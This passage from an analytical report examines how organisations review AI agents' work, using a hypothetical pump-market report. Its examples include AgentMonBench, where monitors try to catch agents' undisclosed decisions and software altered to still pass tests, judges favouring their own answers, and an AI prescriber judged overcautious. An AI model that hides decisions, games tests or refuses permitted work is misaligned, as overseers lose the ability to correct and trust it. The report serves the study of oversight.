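chance that the answer is wrong × loss if it is > cost of review + cost of the extra delay.

For the market-size claim, the left side is $200. An idle analyst costs $20, so the claim goes to review. If the analyst has a long queue and one more claim would cause $250 of delay elsewhere, the system accepts the figure unchecked. The rule omits the detection rate because Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Measured detection rates for human reviewers contradict this assumption.

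Their system learns how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but only from reviewed answers, since nobody checks the accepted ones. If the first few reviews at one level happened to go well, a simple system could start accepting every answer at that level and never get the data to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until there are enough reviews to support a higher one. They prove that the extra loss from learning, averaged over all answers, shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate. The proof assumes that the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same, so it wouldn't cover a period in which a supplier replaces the model.

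### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal filtering is designed for longer texts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced it for language models. It works like this:

1. Collect *n* earlier texts of the same kind, split them into claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each text, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is true.
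4. Sort these *n* thresholds from low to high and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the share of texts that may still contain an error.
5. In a new text, remove every claim that doesn't score above that threshold.

With 99 earlier reports and *α* = 10%, the threshold is the 90th of the 99 earlier thresholds, counting up from the lowest. The new report also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new report is just like the old ones, its lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case every claim left in the report is true.

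The guarantee means that at least 90% of filtered reports will contain no false claims, not that 90% of the claims will be true. That is a demanding standard for a report with 200 claims, since a single false claim with a high score pushes the report's safe threshold above that score. Mohri and Hashimoto worked with much shorter texts. On biographies written by GPT-4, filtering raised the share with no errors from 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims.

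*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that had reference documents in their prompts. At strict targets it often removed every claim, and an empty answer counts as error-free. The guarantee failed when the earlier texts came from a different model than the new ones, most clearly in mathematics. When the researchers replaced some true claims in the new texts with plausible false ones, the share of error-free texts fell far below the target. Putting similar false claims in the earlier texts restored that share but left many more answers empty.

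In a more encouraging finding for firms with limited budgets, small programs that test whether a document supports a claim scored claims as well as language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The guarantee is also an average over all texts, and according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), it may not hold for every topic. Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees for separate groups of questions. Without that extension, a firm could meet its 90% target overall while its reports on import rules fell far short of it.

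Researchers have adapted the method in other ways that matter for business documents. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes the problem of interdependent claims. If the filter removes the market size but keeps the sales forecast calculated from it, the forecast is no longer supported. A method called coherent factuality keeps a claim only together with the claims that support it, but somebody has to supply a correct map of these dependencies. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies filtering to answers that combine several retrieved documents. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) makes a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it, so "The duty on pumps is 5%" might become "the country charges a duty on imported pumps".

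The pump manufacturer still needs to know the duty. The filter is therefore more useful to a consulting team for deciding what to review than for producing the final text, and the team can send the removed claims to whoever can check them. Filtering also can't supply anything the agent left out.

### Finding the decisions in a long task

An agent that works for hours makes many decisions that never appear as claims in its report. It may drop incomplete records, change a definition or use another source when the intended one is unavailable. Reading the full log of its work would take a reviewer too long, so some systems use a second model, called a monitor, to pick out the decisions a person should check.

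*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests how well monitors do this in software projects. The benchmark sorts the decisions into two classes. An agent must disclose a decision that breaks an explicit instruction, changes the meaning of the task or the evidence it may use, risks substantial rework or a wrong explanation of the results, or would probably change what the user wants. Decisions that are less risky and easier to reverse are worth disclosing if they still affect matters such as scope, quality or cost. In the pump project, counting household pumps as part of the market would belong in the first class, and leaving small distributors out of an appendix would probably belong in the second.

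AgentMonBench has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to notice which behaviours of the finished software the description no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each project so that the software no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses records of real work with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

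Eight models served as monitors. On FeedbackTrace, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of the sessions. When Sun and colleagues grouped each record into requests, actions and responses before showing it to the monitor, the range rose to 37–61%. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the ungrouped records to 42% on the longest third.

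Every session in that test contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that needed no disclosure and asked three of the monitors to tell them apart. These are the results with grouped records:

| Monitor | Sessions with a decision to disclose that it flagged | Other sessions that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
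| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed few serious decisions because it flagged nearly every run. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but most of its flags would still be false alarms if serious decisions were rare. If 10 of 100 runs contained one, GLM-5.3 would flag about five of those 10 and about 14 of the other 90. A reviewer who read only the flagged runs would skip about four-fifths of the runs but miss nearly half of the serious decisions.

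The monitors mostly failed because they misjudged the material they were given. That material contained the relevant events in all the FeedbackTrace failures that Sun and colleagues examined. More reasoning might help, since the models ran with reasoning switched off or set low. But the test may overstate how well monitors perform, because it contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. Decisions that users missed could be harder to detect.

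### Simple risk tiers

A firm can also divide claims into tiers by type and fix the review for each one. A scheme for the pump report might look like this:

| Tier | Claims | Review |
|---|---|---|
| High | Laws, duties, licences, contract terms | A lawyer or customs broker checks every claim |
| Medium | Market sizes, prices, competitors' shares | An analyst checks each figure against its source |
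| Low | General background | Nobody checks individual claims |

On the three claims at the start of this section, the tiers lead to the same decisions as the expected-loss rule. They are cruder because they ignore differences within a tier. Under the tiers, the analyst would check a market figure with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, even though the check costs $20 and prevents only $7 of expected loss. The tiers also don't help a lawyer who has 45 minutes decide what to check first.

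But tiers need no calibration data and don't depend on the agent's confidence. An agent that confidently gives the wrong import duty every time can get past a threshold or a conformal filter, whereas the high tier sends the duty to a customs broker regardless. The tiers also remain valid when the model is replaced. Their main weakness is that a claim can be sorted into the wrong tier. For example, "Farmers here mostly use surface pumps" looks like background, but an error in it would be costly if the manufacturer sells only submersible pumps and the whole market estimate depends on that sentence.

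Lonkar's framework keeps the main advantage of tiers and adds measurement. A firm decides which fields are critical, such as amounts, signs and account numbers, and sets a separate error limit for them before it sees any test results. Good performance on other fields can't make up for exceeding that limit. Lonkar also proves that a sample without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. After *n* checks with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

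Combined with the break-even rates, this shows where the tiers should begin and end. To justify skipping the lawyer's check on claims about statutory requirements, the firm would need evidence that fewer than 0.13% of those claims are wrong, which means about 2,250 checks in a row without an error. Few firms will ever have that many for one agent and one country, so these claims belong in a tier where someone always checks. For market sizes, about 210 checks without an error would be enough. A firm could collect that many, so confidence scores and routers are most useful in this tier.

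## What helps a reviewer catch more errors?

Many reviewers miss errors because they run only general checks, as Dissanayake and colleagues found in their coding experiment. The most useful aids therefore direct reviewers to the places where errors could be.

### Questions before acceptance

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used them first, in forms such as checklists and a rule that doctors must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried them on an agent's plan, the list of steps it proposes to follow. A plan is much shorter than the draft the agent writes from it, and a mistake in the plan can affect everything that follows.

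In their experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the draft repeated it. Participants first rated how ready the output was. What came next depended on their group:

- The assumptions group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed about the task. They could pick a suggested answer or write their own.
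- The what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Another group answered both questions.
- The comparison group just clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The assumptions group accepted faulty output least often and the what-if group most often. That was the only significant difference in overreliance between any two groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that asking about assumptions, or asking both questions, works better than asking nothing. The assumptions question didn't measurably increase the mental load of the tasks, and participants found it less demanding than the two questions together.

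A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict these results. In it, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. But the adjusted analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and shows people doing better on the faulty outputs, while the unadjusted averages show them doing worse. Swapping the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback would produce exactly this pattern. If the labels were swapped, the adjusted analysis supports the assumptions question, but Ghosh and colleagues report the 55% figure as lower accuracy.

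Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the question can help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. The question led them back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material. In the pump project, the step might be "Find the import duty on pumps", which assumes that the company will ship complete pumps. Someone who knows that the company intends to ship parts could correct that assumption before the agent starts writing.

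The question takes little time, but someone has to write the suggested answers. GPT-4o wrote them for the experiment, and any assumption missing from a model's output won't be among the suggestions. Staff may also start to answer mechanically after reviewing many plans, which a one-hour session can't show. Staff opinions are a poor guide to which questions to keep. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, though the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the most effective forcing functions were often the ones people found frustrating.

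### Links to the evidence

An agent can link each claim to the passage that supports it, which mainly saves the reviewer time. If Ana needs three minutes to find the evidence for a claim herself, checking all 200 claims in the pump report takes ten hours. If a link to the right row of the right table cuts that to 30 seconds per claim, checking them all takes an hour and 40 minutes.

An article from the accountancy body ACCA advises readers to treat output without verifiable references as unsubstantiated. This is sensible, but a claim with a reference can be unsubstantiated too. In *AI Output*, a blog post for internal auditors, Hom (2026) recalls recent cases in which accounting firms published AI hallucinations. Some of the sources the AI cited didn't exist, and human reviewers hadn't noticed. They may have taken a citation as a sign that someone had checked it.

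A link to the source passage lets a reviewer spot an invented source immediately, because there is nothing to open. It helps less when the source is real but covers something else, such as when the agent claims that pump imports grew 12% but cites a table for all farm machinery. A reviewer who opens the link, sees "12%" and moves on will miss the error. The reviewer can catch it by noting which product, place and year the passage covers before comparing it with the claim. A program can do the simpler check of whether the agent's quotation appears word for word in the source.

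Links can also do harm if nobody opens them. Marusich and colleagues found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them, but were no more accurate. A page full of links could have the same effect. A firm can log how many links its reviewers open.

### Checking outside the conversation

ICAEW, another accountancy body, advises its members to check every technical claim against a trusted source, such as a professional tax reference service. Asking the agent to confirm its own claim is a weaker check, because the same model writes the reply and may just produce more arguments for the claim, as GPT-4 did with the BCG consultants. A customs schedule lists the same duty regardless of what was said in the conversation. Checking every claim against a source is a lot of work, though, so a team would normally do it only where the expected loss from an error justifies the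 effort.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched people choose between checking an article with AI and without it. The researchers wrote the article, which was about the film industry, from a dataset of 1,724 films, and gave 22 people a browser extension with four tools. Two of the tools, an automatic checker and a chatbot, ran on GPT-4.1. The other two, a searchable table and a chart builder, used no AI.

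Participants often used the tools without AI to test the AI's conclusions. On 55 occasions, someone drew a chart after the automatic checker had finished. Ten people treated a chart they had made themselves as enough to settle a claim. After the automatic checker returned a wrong verdict, one participant gave up on it and relied mainly on charts. Another compared the checker with the chatbot and got two different correlations from the same data. The mismatch revealed a problem but didn't show which figure was right.

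Checking without AI takes skill. Participants who found charts difficult fell back on AI tools that they trusted less. A consulting firm could face the same problem if it told a junior analyst to verify a tariff category without teaching them to read the schedule. Calling a customs broker would then be a better outside check.

### Working before reading the answer

A reviewer can also do some of the work before looking at the agent's version. Suppose an analyst knows roughly how many pumps importers sell and writes down an estimate of 35,000 to 45,000 pumps a year for the whole market. The agent's figure of 78,000, which counts many pumps twice, then immediately looks too high. If the analyst reads the agent's figure first, they may find reasons to believe it.

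The FYI study shows that people differ in whether they prefer to use AI before or after their own analysis. Nine participants mostly started with the AI tools and confirmed the result themselves, six mostly started with their own analysis and then used AI, and four did both at once. One of the six said that a chart made them 90% confident and the automatic check supplied the rest. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues don't compare the groups' accuracy. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because participants chose their own approach and those with more data experience tended to use less AI.

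Reviewers who form an opinion first can become attached to a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams often rejected correct advice when a second AI system agreed with their initial mistake. The larger objection is the time required, since doing the whole job independently removes the reason for using an agent. This method therefore suits the few figures on which a report's conclusion depends. A five-minute estimate is often enough to expose a figure that is wrong by a factor of two.

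### What a second AI leaves behind

All these methods take up a reviewer's time, so many firms would like another AI to do the checking. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some already use one, a practice it describes in its headline as "an accident waiting to happen". It cites a survey by the research company GWI in which 81% of UK business leaders used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The reported consequences included customer complaints (35%), financial losses (26%) and reputational damage (24%). The 56% covers leaders in general, not just those who cross-check, so it doesn't show whether cross-checking made such decisions more or less common.

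Whether it is depends on which errors the checker misses. If a share *e* of claims is wrong, the checker misses a share *m* of those errors, and someone corrects all the errors it finds, then

share of claims still wrong = *e* × *m*.

For the pump report, where 5% of claims are wrong, this gives:

| | Errors missed | Wrong claims left out of 200 | Share still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 10 | 5% |
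| Checker whose mistakes are independent of the agent's | 20% | 2 | 1% |
| Checker that shares the agent's blind spots | 60% | 6 | 3% |

Two checkers could be equally accurate on a standard test, but one of them would catch fewer of the agent's errors if the claims the agent gets wrong are also the ones that checker finds hardest.

Adding a checker can even increase errors if reviewers become less careful because of it. Suppose Ana catches 60% of the errors when she is the only reviewer, which leaves 2% of the claims wrong. With the weaker checker in place, she assumes most of the work is done and catches only 30% of the errors that reach her. The checker leaves 3% of the claims wrong and Ana misses 70% of those, so 2.1% are still wrong, slightly more than when she reviewed alone.

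### The claim that the checker never flagged

The FYI study also measured how well its automatic checker worked. The article contained six planted claims. Three were true, two were misleading, and one could be neither proved nor disproved from the data. The checker wrote and ran code on the dataset, drew a chart and gave a verdict. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues compared its verdicts and the participants' with their own in 79 cases:

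| Researchers' verdict | Cases | Checker agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

The checker was almost perfect on true claims that could be verified from the data. It missed 59% of the misleading claims, close to the miss rate of the weaker checker in the earlier example. Most of these misses came from one sentence. The data showed that dramas had the highest average rating, but the article inferred from this that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. A program that recalculates the average will confirm the number and can easily miss the unsupported inference. The checker always labelled the unverifiable claim as verified or misleading.

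The 79 cases are repeated verdicts on six claims, so the percentages could change a lot with another article. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. Participants had often seen the checker's verdict before giving theirs, so their 76% doesn't measure unaided human skill. They still seemed to sense which question was harder. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 when they called a claim unverifiable and 6.6 when they called one verified.

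### How often models make the same mistake

Several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

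The 60% is not the share of errors that a checker would miss. Suppose the checker answers the question itself and accepts the claim if the two answers match. Then

share of errors missed = chance that the checker is also wrong × chance that both give the same wrong answer.

If the checker also answers half of the questions that the first model got wrong incorrectly, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the first model's errors.

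Kim and colleagues found more overlap in errors between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. But buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two models that both gave the right answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error.

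Models' errors overlapped even more on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, including about nine-tenths of the questions the vote got wrong. It is therefore more useful to send a lawyer the claims that models disagree on than to settle those claims by vote, although with 15 models the lawyer would have many disagreements to read.

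A market-entry report also contains forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. It puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, based on earlier research. If three forecasts are unbiased, have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation *r*, averaging them leaves

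(1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3

of the original mean squared error. That is 85% when *r* is 0.77 and 47% when *r* is 0.2, so asking three models for a sales forecast improves it far less than asking three people with independent views. The comparison between models and people is rough, because they answered different questions. A surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with more surprises will show higher correlations for anyone.

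### Choosing a separate checker

The model that wrote a claim is its least independent checker. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each model was overall. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models as checkers. For recent reasoning models, checking helped most when the answer came from a different family of models, less when it came from the same family, and hardly at all when a model checked its own answers.

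Models can also favour their own work when they compare answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) analysed 13,760 judgements of medical answers and found that models systematically ranked their own answers higher than outside models did. Giving them a scoring guide didn't remove the bias. The paper recommends panels of judges from different model families. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family.

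A second model from a separate company still needs to be strong to be a useful checker. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether a second model's reaction to an answer reveals errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. When models with 59–67% accuracy checked a small model with 39% accuracy, the best score from the second model had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the first model's uncertainty. When similar-sized models differed in accuracy by eight points or less, the second model's 0.70 to 0.75 was worse than the 0.82 to 0.85 for the first model's uncertainty. A firm that uses one of the strongest models as its agent may not find a clearly stronger model to check it.

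Judges have other biases that affect which answers they accept. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), an industrial study that used the same model as writer and judge, had a person review 20 of the results. The reviewer agreed that the answers marked as better were more useful, but found the judge more lenient towards wordy answers than a human engineer might be. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges, found that only one had no length-related bias, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such biases. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) has one model audit another judge's reasoning as well as its verdict, because a biased verdict can look sound on its own.

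### Which claims a second AI can check

The researchers who recommend separate judges are right about claims that a model can test against material in front of it. Woollacott's headline is closer to the truth for claims that depend on a situation the checker knows nothing about. The pump report has both kinds:

| Error in the pump report | Would a separate AI checker find it? |
|---|---|
| A total doesn't match the rows above it | Almost always, if it recalculates the total with code |
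| A price comes from the wrong year of the cited table | Often, if it has the table |
| The draft infers from one region's sales that all farmers prefer submersible pumps | Unreliably |
| The draft applies the duty on complete pumps to parts | Only if it has the shipping plan and compares the two |
| The profit forecast relies on a discount that the sales director promised in a meeting | No, unless someone tells it about the promise |

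These answers are judgements based on the studies above, not measured rates. Adding more checkers wouldn't supply a missing fact, even if they all agreed. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the general point that models may agree because of shared training, so their agreement may not be independent verification. Checkers can also miss flaws of method. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the AI grading aid overlooked some of the circular models.

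A firm can measure its checker's miss rate, and Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of model and judge against known answers. If an analyst plants errors in a report, they may be ones that neither the agent nor the checker would make, and the checker will look better than it is. The agent's real errors from past projects make a fairer test because they include the ones that the two models share. If the checker misses 10 of 50 such errors, its true miss rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to rule out 60%. Even this test somewhat understates the miss rate, because the firm's record contains only the errors that somebody found.

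## How do organisations gain and lose trust as agents take on harder work?

People who use an agent for months let it act without approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) documents this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

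### Better oversight or growing complacency

Anthropic interprets these trends as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users focus their attention where it is needed.

The figures could also reflect growing complacency. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, and the interruption rate doesn't count refusals, so interruptions could rise as people switch to auto-approval even if they step in less often overall. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they supply context or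 corrections in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder concludes that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

Experience may not explain the whole difference either. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

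The detection rate would differ between the two interpretations, but the study doesn't report it. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are somewhat reassuring. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff seem to have stepped in less as the agent improved, which is consistent with calibrated trust.

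Harder work gets less supervision, though. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The agent partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but that helps only if it detects its own uncertainty.

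Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns in Claude Code, about 45 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Few firms would leave an agent unsupervised on tasks as long as its time horizon, since it fails half of them.

Interviews give a closer view of what supervision involves. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 developers described how they oversee coding agents. They put a lot of effort in before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, drafting a plan with it and splitting work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

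- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the work.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The last shortcut is the most worrying for a consulting firm. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". A consultant who has never read a tariff schedule could review the pump report the same way.

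Some of the developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and think developers may have monitored so little because the tasks were small. That explanation will apply less as tasks get longer. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the findings may not apply to today's agents or to other companies.

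*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. People who face constant approval requests stop reading them closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in which the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

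Most of the evidence comes from research on other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts, so the paper gives reason for concern but doesn't measure how quickly an agent's supervisors lose skill. Passi also worked on the interview study, which the paper cites several times, so the two aren't independent. Mitchell and colleagues propose that firms train reviewers to notice fatigue, rotate them, and keep them practising the work that the agent now does. These remedies are cheap enough to try before the evidence is complete. On the pump team, for example, an analyst could size one market in ten by hand.

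### How a good record justifies less review

A firm can check a random sample of an agent's outputs and use the results to decide how much review the rest need, rather than approve everything or trust its impressions. An output can be a claim, a figure or a whole report, as long as the firm always counts the same thing.

If the agent's error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, 60 outputs would all be correct only 4.6% of the time. A firm that finds no errors in 60 can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives the rule of three, which Lonkar's framework for financial documents also uses:

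upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

To support a limit of 1%, the firm needs 300 outputs without an error. If it finds errors, the limit is higher:

| Errors found | Upper limit after 60 checks | Upper limit after 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | about 8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | about 10% | 2.1% |

Under staged autonomy, an agent's checked record on a task determines how closely people review that task. Suppose Carla, who manages the consulting team, wants to check only one in ten of the agent's market figures instead of all of them. She decides in advance that an error rate of up to 1% is acceptable, then has Ana check 300 randomly chosen figures. If Ana finds no errors, Carla can reduce the review.

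Reviewers have to choose the figures they check at random. If they pick the ones that look suspicious or are quickest to look up, they learn little about the rest. The checks should also be independent. A wrong exchange rate can spoil every price in a report, so 300 figures from three reports provide much less evidence than one figure from each of 300 reports.

### When a clean record misleads

The 1% limit applies only to the mix of work in the sample. Suppose 285 of Ana's 300 checks were on market figures and 15 were on import rules. The 15 clean checks on import rules show only that the error rate there is below about 18%. If Carla then gives the agent a series of reports on import rules, the 1% limit no longer applies. An agent usually gets harder work because it did well on easier work, so its record will often come from tasks easier than the next one.

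A firm also needs to build a new track record for each new model, because the model may be better on average and still make errors that the old one didn't. The firm can keep a set of past tasks with known answers and run each new version on them before deciding how far to rely on the old model's record. It should then check more outputs for a while, because the past tasks don't test how the new version handles unfamiliar ones.

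The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the sample. If they find only a share *D* of them, the limit becomes

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *D*).

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of the silent errors. If a firm's reviewers catch errors at that rate, finding none in 300 outputs can only support an upper limit of about 2.6% on the agent's error rate, and finding none in 60 can only support one of about 13%. If reviewers become less careful, they will find fewer errors, and the firm may think that its agent is improving.

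An organisation can tell these possibilities apart by planting known errors in some of the outputs, counting how many the reviewer finds, and removing the rest before the work goes out. Airport security tests screeners the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If Ana finds 16 of 20 planted errors, her measured detection rate is 80%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Carla's limit of 1% then rises to 1.25%, or to 1.8% if Ana's true rate is at the bottom of that range.

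Swapped digits are easy to plant and find, so a test made of them would overstate Ana's ability to find errors. Errors from the agent's past work, including situational ones such as the duty on complete pumps, give a more realistic figure. Planting errors may also help reviewers stay alert when the agent makes few of its own. Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, since they may otherwise see the test as a trap and lose trust in their manager.

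### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

The US state of Utah provides a rare published example of staged autonomy. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule:

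| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

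To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The system handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

By the rule of three, if none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That would be alarming for an unfamiliar treatment, but doctors have prescribed such treatments for decades. A firm that gives an agent a new kind of work usually has no such history. The agreement target is also imprecise in a small group. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run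 rate could be between about 89% and 98%.

Reviewing a 10% sample is a slow way to detect that a system has got worse. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a month and an update raises its rate of unsuitable prescriptions from 1% to 5%. The month's sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one unsuitable prescription. At the old rate the chance was already 18%, so finding one wouldn't prove that anything had changed. Reviewing every case with a side effect helps somewhat, because patients report problems that the sample misses. Businesses may not get such reports in time, because a client who receives a wrong market estimate may not notice for years.

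In an earlier Utah pilot, the rate at which physicians agreed with an AI system depended on how agreement was counted. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and its physicians reviewed the system's decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. In the other cases, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the renewals. Only the 97% figure would meet Nolla's 95% target.

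The higher figure is biased towards the AI because only disagreements got a second opinion. A second physician might also have objected to some renewals that the first approved. A consulting firm would inflate its agent's record in the same way if it asked a senior colleague to reconsider every error Ana reported but none of the claims she passed.

Physicians also judged the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Doctronic can adjust the system to approve more, but the existing record comes from the current version, and a new version might approve renewals that the current one rightly declined.

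Doctronic's figures come from its own physicians, and Utah has started an independent review. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system was already live by the time the board found out. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which physicians review the renewals, so the schedule has at least kept the company from moving ahead quickly.

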